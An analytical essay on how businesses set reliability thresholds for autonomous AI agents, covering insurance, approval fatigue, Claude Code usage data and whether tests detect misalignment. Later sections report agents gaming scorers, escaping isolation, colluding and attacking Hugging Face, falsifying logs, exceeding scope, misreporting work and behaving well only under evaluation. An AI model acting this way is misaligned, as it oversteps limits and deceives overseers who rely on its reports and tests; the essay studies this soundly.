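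A vendor with nothing to hide may still refuse to offer a full warranty, because repaying losses could use up its revenue. If it charged $0.50 per invoice and each mistake cost $50,000, this would happen at an error rate of one in 100,000. If each mistake cost $500, it would happen at one in 1,000, the same as the clerk's rate. Full warranties are therefore most plausible for inexpensive mistakes, which buyers least need covered.

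A narrower warranty could set a tolerated error rate directly. For example, a vendor might promise to refund its fees or pay a fixed sum if more than one payment in a thousand is wrong. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures something similar for an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool. A buyer learns more from a warranty like this than from a general promise of quality, because the vendor or its insurer loses money if the error rate is too high. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an error and who checks.

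### Whether insurers will police agents

Insurers have made other technologies safer. Fire insurers founded the US association that still drafts fire codes, and car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests have influenced how cars are built. CSIS cites both examples to argue that insurers could do the same for AI. If an insurer charged $7.50 per invoice for an agent with an error rate of 0.01% and $3.75 for one with half that rate, a company using the agent would have a reason to pay up to $3.75 more per invoice for the better one.

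This works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart. If it can't, it has to charge both companies about the same, and the company with the better agent may decide insurance isn't worth the price. The insurer is then left with worse risks and has to raise its premiums. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found some signs of this. Firms that had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in cover than others.

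Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, insurers' questionnaires became the standard checklist for companies' computer security, but in about 20 years the industry never developed a way to verify how secure its customers were. Insurers of AI agents could similarly require approval rules and written policies, because these are easy to check, without learning how often the agents make mistakes. These requirements may still prevent harm, but they wouldn't reward a company for choosing a more reliable agent.

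Insurers could demand far more reliability than the average loss justifies, because copies of one agent can fail together and lead all of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistakes. Its losses average $10 million a year, but if all the agents run on one model and fail together, it pays $1 billion in one year out of 100.

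The insurer needs access to almost $1 billion to survive that year. If keeping this money available costs 5% a year, it adds nearly $50 million to an average loss of $10 million, a loading of about 500%. That loading lowers the invoice agent's highest acceptable error rate from 0.013% to 0.003%, about a thirtieth of the clerk's. In practice, insurers would probably offer lower limits instead of charging so much. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but worried about a failure that hit many companies at once.

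Companies can also avoid insurers' standards by bearing their own losses, and the largest can do so most easily. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the US law firm Fenwick, suggests that companies consider captives, which are insurers they own, for AI risks that are hard to insure elsewhere. A captive lets a company set its own conditions, so the company could let an agent work without the human approval that an outside insurer would require.

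AI developers have the most influence over how reliable agents are, but outside insurers carry only part of their risk. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS. Econofact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money for such costs. A developer that pays for its own mistakes still has a reason to prevent them, but it doesn't face an insurer's checks before taking on the risk.

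A company and its insurer may both have too little incentive to prevent the largest losses. Suppose an agent could cause $500 million of harm to other people, and the company that runs it has $20 million in assets and a $50 million policy. The insurer prices only the first $50 million, and the company can lose only its own $20 million. The premium therefore reflects a tenth of the possible harm, and the company could find it profitable to run an agent that does more damage than it is worth. AIUC's report describes a hypothetical severe event with direct losses of about $100 billion, roughly 2,000 times Munich Re's limit. As Rosanes notes, this is a scenario and not a forecast, and AIUC would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

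The same report, summarised in GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophes, it suggests developers might insure each other or governments might cover losses above a certain level. A government guarantee would make cover easier to buy, but it could lower the reliability that insurers demand, because they would no longer pay for the worst failures. To preserve the incentive for reliability, the government would have to price the guarantee by each agent's risk, and it would face the same shortage of data as private insurers.

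## Whether the demands weaken as agents become familiar

In January, a company might require a person to approve every payment its agent makes, and by December it might let most payments go out unapproved. If the agent has become more reliable, it may now meet the same standard. If it makes as many mistakes as before, the demand has weakened and will delay unsupervised work by less than the original rule implied.

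### Telling erosion from justified trust

The drop in approvals looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company would have to audit a random sample of payments at both dates:

| Audit in January | Audit in December | Likely reason for dropping approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% wrong | 0.05% wrong | The agent improved |
| None wrong out of 300 | 3 wrong out of 30,000 | The company learned that the agent was already good |
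| 0.5% wrong | 0.5% wrong | Erosion |

In the second row, the agent may not have changed. But 300 correct payments show only that its error rate is probably below 1%, so the company had good reason to keep checking in January and much less in December. A company can also reasonably check less if mistakes now cost it less, for example because its bank has started letting it recall payments.

Researchers without audits can track the same people between updates, while the agent stays the same. If people supervise it less over that period, a better agent can't be the reason, although learning still could be. Researchers can also plant mistakes and count how many of them people catch, which measures how much people still check without relying on what they report.

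### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

The most detailed usage data are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

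The rise in auto-approval could mean that users are supervising agents less carefully. Experienced users no longer check each action, and interrupting is too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. Anthropic instead thinks it more likely that users move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. New users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can just refuse.

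The interruptions only modestly support Anthropic's reading. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users already had what they needed. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, corrective interruptions rose only from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the sessions that ran without approval may not be the ones that people interrupted.

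Both trends could appear even if no user changed their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the tool but only 30 of the 80 do, the auto-approval share among those who remain is 40%. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. That is heavy use, though a later Anthropic study puts average use at 20 hours a week. These people were also working with newer models by then, so the effects of their experience are hard to separate from the effects of improvements in the agent.

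Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to change the default setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more interruptions regardless of how closely anyone is watching. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, but the same smooth rise would appear if users were becoming more careless.

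Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence of justified trust, because they cover performance as well as supervision. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users do refuse some requests, and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. But people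 have more reasons to reject a plan than a command to run a test.

Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting mistakes. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent presumably did not become safer within a session, so this looks like attention fading over a few hours.

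The result probably exaggerates the problem in real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automated check.

Software practitioners describe a similar but slower decline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about how they handle permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. Almost half believed that they read requests carefully. Many paid more attention to risky requests, with 77% looking more closely at those to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full administrative access. These answers fit the idea that supervision becomes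 better targeted, but they are self-reports, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tool that learned from them could turn a tired user's clicks into a standing permission. Users already create such permissions themselves. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without further approval, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such a rule stays in force until someone removes it, so it can remain after the reason for it has gone.

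People also approve a smaller share of agents' actions when there are too many to approve. Anthropic estimates that, among customers who build on its models, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, and human involvement fell without anyone having to show that agents were more reliable on them. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared to be irreversible.

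It is harder to show that fatigue causes damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), users had let the agent act without asking for approval, which is within the 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions that ran this way. The reports don't show that auto-approved sessions do more damage than others, although the reports and the Claude Code figures may cover different tools and users. Attackers could make fatigue more dangerous by provoking it. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

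Companies may find it hard to reverse the decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee automated systems lose the skills that oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as a system does more by itself. If clerks stop matching invoices for a year and their company then brings back manual approval, they may catch fewer errors than they did before.

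Fatigue, like rushing in the earlier invoice example, can even make it look sensible to stop checking. If a tired reviewer catches only 5% of $50,000 mistakes, a $4 review costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below 0.16%, which is still worse than the clerk's 0.1%.

### When the vendor changes the default

A vendor can also remove manual approval for most of its users by changing a default setting. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an optional mode in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks each action. On 14 August, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

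Whether this counts as erosion depends on how well the classifier does the job people were doing. It blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. If that result carries over to real work, Anthropic has raised the standard in practice while removing human approval. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, and Anthropic called that version arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

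The new default means that one vendor, rather than many separate users, chooses what error rate to tolerate. The vendor knows more than any single customer about how often its agent fails. It also gains when customers leave the agent running for longer, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. Since August, a rise in the number of sessions without manual approval has been poor evidence of growing trust, because many users may never have changed the setting.

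### Why a clean record misleads

Users have trouble judging rare failures from their own experience. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake in one payment out of 2,000. The chance that a company sees no such mistake in its first 500 payments is (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

Managers at the 78% of companies that don't see the mistake in 500 payments may conclude that it never happens. The other 22% see it at least once, which suggests a rate of one in 500 or higher, at least four times the true rate. No company can get the right figure from its own 500 payments, though the average across all companies would be about right. If managers act on what they have seen, most will be too lenient and the rest too strict.

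Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 2,000 payments, each mistake costs $50,000, and a $4 review catches 80% of them. The review prevents an average loss of $20 per payment, or $10,000 over 500 payments. But 78% of companies would have no mistakes in their first 500 payments, so their managers would see only that they had spent $2,000 on reviews that caught nothing. If a company then stops reviewing and the agent makes 12,000 payments over the next year, it should expect six mistakes. The 500 payments without a mistake were weak evidence of reliability, because by the rule of three they show only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%.

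Psychologists have found that people treat rare events differently when they learn the odds from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered participants a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the participants who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons that drew sample outcomes.

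This is partly because people in the second group typically drew only about 15 samples, split between the two options. With seven or eight draws from the risky option, nearly half would never have seen the loss. People in this group also gave more weight to their most recent draws. A company with an invoice agent is in a similar position, because although it has more trials, the failure is also much rarer. If vendors or insurers published error rates based on many customers, companies could use those rates instead of guessing the odds from their own records.

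Misplaced confidence of this kind can shorten the delay considerably. Suppose a company planned to keep a reviewer until its agent made only one ruinous mistake in 10,000 payments, but drops the reviewer after 500 clean payments, when the agent's actual rate is one in 2,000. That rate is five times what the company planned to accept. If error rates halve every four months, the company has let the agent work alone about nine months early.

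### Competition and the normalisation of deviance

A competitor's clean record can be just as misleading. If ten rival companies drop the review, each saves $4 per payment, and after 500 payments seven or eight of them will have had no failure that a reviewer would have caught. A manager who keeps her reviewer then has higher costs than those companies and no visible benefit. Competition may therefore lead companies to adopt a lower standard before the failures that would discredit it have happened.

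The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to describe how an entire organisation can drift in this way. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they come to regard the departure as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years. Each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve. By the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers who worried about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, and the managers who overruled them sincerely believed that it was safe.

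This differs from approval fatigue because someone who reads every request carefully can still apply a weakened standard. Suppose a company requires approval for every payment above $10,000. During a busy month-end, the head of finance lets the agent send a few without approval, and nothing goes wrong, so she does the same the next month. A year later, she tells a new manager that only payments above $50,000 need approval, although nobody has checked whether the agent is reliable enough for the higher limit.

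Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already show the same pattern. Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles, and each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Their historical evidence comes from the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that these cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Some organisations that relaxed a rule were probably right that it was too strict, but those cases attract far fewer investigations.

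Companies that use agents sometimes have warning signs, as the shuttle engineers did. Gusto, a payroll company, found that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks were probably false alarms. But if dangerous attempts become routine and staff feel reassured because the classifier stopped them, they are treating near misses as proof of safety, as NASA did.

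### When experience makes people stricter

Experience can also make people less forgiving. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described earlier, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

These results are compatible with people becoming more lenient towards agents, because mistakes were easy to see in the experiments. Forecasts are nearly always slightly off, so participants saw the model err repeatedly. An agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong will make about ten mistakes in 500 payments, enough to keep any manager careful. If the agent fails only once in 2,000 payments, most managers will see no mistakes over those 500. People may therefore become less careful as agents improve, even if the remaining mistakes are the most expensive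 ones.

Later experiments suggest that aversion can fade. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience* (2021), Filiz and colleagues asked people to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. A computer was right 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for people's own guesses. With feedback, participants became more willing to rely on the computer, and their trust was justified because following it was the better choice from the start.

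Evidence from longer use is mixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections. Participants in the three-wave survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also came to see AI as more reliable. But among students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), the share reporting more trust fell from 49% after first using a coding assistant to 39% after extended use, while the share reporting less trust rose from 17% to 37%.

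Large repeated surveys show no sign that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on more than 49,000 responses, reports that developers' use of AI tools kept rising while their trust fell. The share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*. Two Quinnipiac University polls, covered in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, found that the share of Americans who used AI for research grew from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in spring 2026, while the share who trusted its information most of the time stayed at about 21%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a recent Pew survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, the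 same share as in 2023.

These polls mostly concern AI's answers or AI in general, and each samples different people, so they can't show how any individual's view of agents changed. They may also fail to detect weakening demands, since people can distrust a tool and still give it more freedom. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), participants kept using chatbots despite their errors because they felt able to do more with them, even though they rejected the idea that an AI could be trustworthy.

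Companies' stated rules became stricter for a while. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) found that the share of firms that were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 45% to 61% in one quarter. The share that barred agents from sensitive data without human oversight rose from 45% to 63%. The second figure was 60% in KPMG's *Q4 AI Pulse*, but with only 130 respondents, the three-point drop could easily be chance. Some firms may have tightened their rules after seeing agents fail, while others may have been writing rules for the first time as they moved from plans to working agents.

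### Whether public failures restore strictness

News of a failure can influence managers who have never seen one. It might make them too strict, because news stories rarely include how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

Self-driving cars are the clearest precedent. After the fatal crashes of early 2018, the American Automobile Association found that 73% of respondents in April 2018 were afraid to ride in one, and the figure was still 71% in January 2019. This fear did not prevent a willing minority from using the cars, as the growth of Waymo's ridership later showed.

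For AI agents, the closest equivalent is the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on Reuters/Ipsos polling from before and after the details became widely known. In September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents, a rise of three points could be chance. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned in September over fears for humanity's survival, and AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so even if the rise is real, the attack may not have caused it. The pollsters did not ask whether agents should need approval before acting.

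Anthropic made auto mode the default about a month after the attack instead of going back to asking for more approvals, and it announced the wider rollout in October. This is only one vendor, and its customers had limited reason to react, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security test, not doing office work. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices could reasonably conclude that the attack revealed little about its own agent's error rate.

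Usage data could show whether the attack changed behaviour. Anthropic could follow a fixed group of experienced users and measure how often they let the agent run without approval each week from June to mid-August, before the default changed. If the rate fell in late July and recovered within a few weeks, the attack made users strict again only briefly. Anthropic's published usage figures do not show those weeks separately.

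After its own agent fails, a company may stay strict only as long as the failure feels recent. Sinch found in a survey that companies switch agents off after failures, but it does not report how long the agents stay off. Suppose a manager judges an agent by its last 500 payments. A serious mistake would count against the agent for about two years if it makes 20 payments a month, but only about two weeks if it makes 1,000, so the companies that use agents most heavily would relax soonest. A written rule could prevent this by requiring approval again after any serious mistake, until the agent has completed a fixed number of audited payments.

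## Whether passing a reliability threshold says anything about misalignment

A company that resists this pressure and lets an agent pay invoices alone only after it passes a strict test has good evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Whether the company has also learned anything about misalignment depends on what the test counts as a failure and whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

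### Accidents, misalignment and a case in between

When an agent misreads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 and overpays a supplier, the harm is an accident, because the agent has no aim behind it that its users would reject. A misaligned agent does have such an aim. It might delete complaints about its work so that the company won't replace it, while its error rate on payments stays at zero.

An "aim" in this sense doesn't require consciousness or desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a system need only behave as if it were reasoning strategically. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Similar behaviour has also arisen without anyone designing it. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they measured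 the replication rate in certain test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

Cases where an agent breaks a rule to finish a task are harder to classify. Suppose payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, the manager is on holiday, and the agent splits an $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000. The supplier gets the right amount on time, as the company wanted, but no manager has approved it. The agent may have misunderstood the rule, which would be a mistake. But if it understood the rule and deliberately avoided it, it put finishing the task above a limit the company meant it to respect, which is a mild form of misalignment. The payment records look the same either way, so to tell which happened, the company would need to look at the agent's reasoning or see what it does after someone explains the rule again.

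False reports are ambiguous for the same reason. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies, found that agents often reported achieving goals they had not achieved. One agent declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. That looks like a malfunction, because the false statements served no apparent purpose. An agent that reports an unpaid invoice as paid so that its task counts as complete would be more worrying.

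### What a clean test shows

How much a pass should reassure the company depends on how much more often aligned agents pass than misaligned ones. Say the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. It runs 1,000 trials, and the agent passes if it has no failures, meaning no wrong payments and no broken rules. Every agent, aligned or not, makes an ordinary mistake in 0.05% of trials, so an aligned agent passes with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If a misaligned agent passes with probability *m*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent is misaligned after it has passed:

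0.1 × *m* / (0.1 × *m* + 0.9 × 0.61)

| How a misaligned agent behaves in the test | Its chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Openly breaks rules in 1% of runs | About 1 in 38,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Breaks rules in 1 run in 10,000 | 55% | 9.1% |
| Behaves as well as an aligned agent | 61% | 10% |

The test is excellent at screening out agents that often break rules openly. But it can't distinguish an aligned agent from one that behaves well whenever someone tests it, because both pass equally often. A misaligned agent can also pass without recognising the test if it has few opportunities to pursue its own aims. For example, an agent that breaks rules once in 10,000 runs will still break one about once a year if it makes 12,000 payments a year.

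The company doesn't know which kind of misaligned agent it might have. If a misaligned agent is equally likely to break rules openly in 1% of runs or to behave perfectly under test, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 5.3%. A longer test hardly lowers it further, because 1,000 trials already rule out nearly all the open rule-breakers. A test of 10,000 trials would mainly reject aligned agents, since fewer than 1% of them would get through without an ordinary mistake.

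Failures are hard to interpret too. Even if every misaligned agent broke rules openly, 78% of the agents that failed would be aligned ones that had made an ordinary mistake. Besides counting failures, the company would have to find out what caused each one.

Passing can even be evidence that an agent is misaligned. If a misaligned agent checked its work more carefully during testing and made ordinary mistakes in only 0.01% of trials, it would pass 90% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that an agent is misaligned from 10% to 14%.

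Kovařík and colleagues consider a similar example, in which a coding assistant might write insecure code on purpose. They start from a 50% chance of misalignment and assume a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. They call this a naive case for safety because it assumes the 1% rate is the same in testing and in real use. An assistant that could tell testing from real use might behave well in all 1,000 tests and then write insecure code in any of the 10,000 real tasks that follow.

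A model shows "evaluation awareness" when its behaviour depends on signs of being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that where models can behave this way, good behaviour in a finite test cannot by itself distinguish an aligned model from one that only behaves well in tests. The latter need not be acting strategically, since it may have learned good habits that hold only in situations resembling its tests. Santos-Grueiro still treats a pass as necessary, though insufficient, evidence of alignment.

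*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that showed almost no misalignment in evaluations but, according to internal analyses, often recognised that it was being evaluated. Its scores therefore could not establish whether its good behaviour was genuine.

### How scoring changes the result

The agent that openly breaks rules fails the company's test only because the company counts a broken rule as a failure. If the company counted only wrong payments, an agent that split one invoice in a hundred to avoid approval would pass as often as an aligned agent, so passing would leave the probability of misalignment at 10%.

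METR faced this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

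| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant for a buyer who needs work done within the rules, but it counts cheating the same as an honest failure. An agent that forges an approval would get the same score as one that gives up on a difficult invoice.

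Scores based only on results can hide a lot of rule-breaking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that had to follow a written policy while managing code repositories and shopping online. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. If such an agent completed 90 tasks out of 100 and broke the policy in 36 of those, its error rate would be 10% by results alone and 46% if violations counted as errors. Scores based on results can also miss failed attempts at cheating. OpenAI's o3 once looked for a leaked solution to a coding task and still didn't solve it, which would be scored as an ordinary failure.

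Even a test that counts cheating counts only the cheating that evaluators detect. If the detected rate falls from 1% of runs to 0.1%, the agent may be cheating less, or evaluators may be missing more of it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

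Some evidence already supports this concern. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and kept the original behaviour. A company that rejects agents for visible rule-breaking should therefore worry about how the developer made the next version pass.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began sharing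 messages, and around 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

This was not an accident in the sense used here. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Like the agent that splits an invoice to avoid approval, they put completing a task above limits they understood, but they did far more damage. Human error also contributed, because OpenAI had unintentionally given the agents impossible tasks.

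A reliability threshold based on results would not have caught this misalignment. Agents given impossible tasks were bound to fail if they followed the rules, so no one could infer their aims from their failures. An agent that fooled the scorer would have looked more reliable than one that honestly gave up.

A threshold for staying within scope would have caught the attack, because even one intrusion into another company's systems would count as a failure. But OpenAI would have found out during the test, when the agents were already doing damage. An earlier test might have missed the problem if it gave solvable tasks to one agent at a time. The agents influenced each other heavily, and more than 90% of the 533 active on the shared message board during the main phase quickly joined the attack. Even 1,000 separate trials are therefore a poor guide to how a large group of agents will behave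 once they can communicate.

Monitoring might have given more warning. According to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues describe, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If OpenAI had treated the first message board as a serious failure, even though it did no outside damage, the company would have had more than a month to respond before the attack.

The investigation has limits that also apply to any threshold that relies on agents' logs. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could see. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done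 something worse or how training had produced the behaviour.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests found that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised scope and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

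A threshold for completed tasks would probably have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra over its predecessor. OpenAI hasn't published the rates, but invented ones show how this could happen. If the new model left 4% of tasks unfinished, down from 10%, but exceeded its scope in 2%, up from 0.5%, its total failure rate would fall from 10.5% to 6% even though the rate of the more serious failures had quadrupled.

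OpenAI noticed the problem because it also tested the model's safety. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which were not named. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's bar was, or whether a model only had to do as well as the previous one. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, whose higher score for professional work doesn't show whether the company solved the problem.

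It is also unclear how much of this was misalignment. OpenAI described the model as deceptive, but an agent that loses track of what it did can produce the same false report as one that hides it. The tests also detected the misbehavior because it happened during testing, so a model that stayed within its scope only during tests would have passed.

### Whether dangerous failures are mostly incoherent

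Misalignment matters less for the choice of threshold if most dangerous failures are random. Random failures are as likely in a realistic test as in use, so an ordinary error rate would measure them well.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of misalignment usually assume that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals with great consistency. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, but he described them as a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. He later helped to turn this idea into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes:

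error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should pay $100 and always pays $110. Its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error is 100 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Its bias is zero and its variance is 100, so its mean squared error is also 100, but its error-incoherence is 1. The agent that always overpays looks more like one pursuing the wrong goal, while the inconsistent agent's behavior looks more like an accident.

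Hägele and colleagues gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Larger models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions but tended to have a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

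From these results, the researchers expect advanced AI to cause industrial accidents sometimes but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, some safeguards that are useless against a shared wrong goal would work well. In one experiment, combining several answers cut variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. This method is harder to apply to actions, since a company can't send a payment ten times and average the results.

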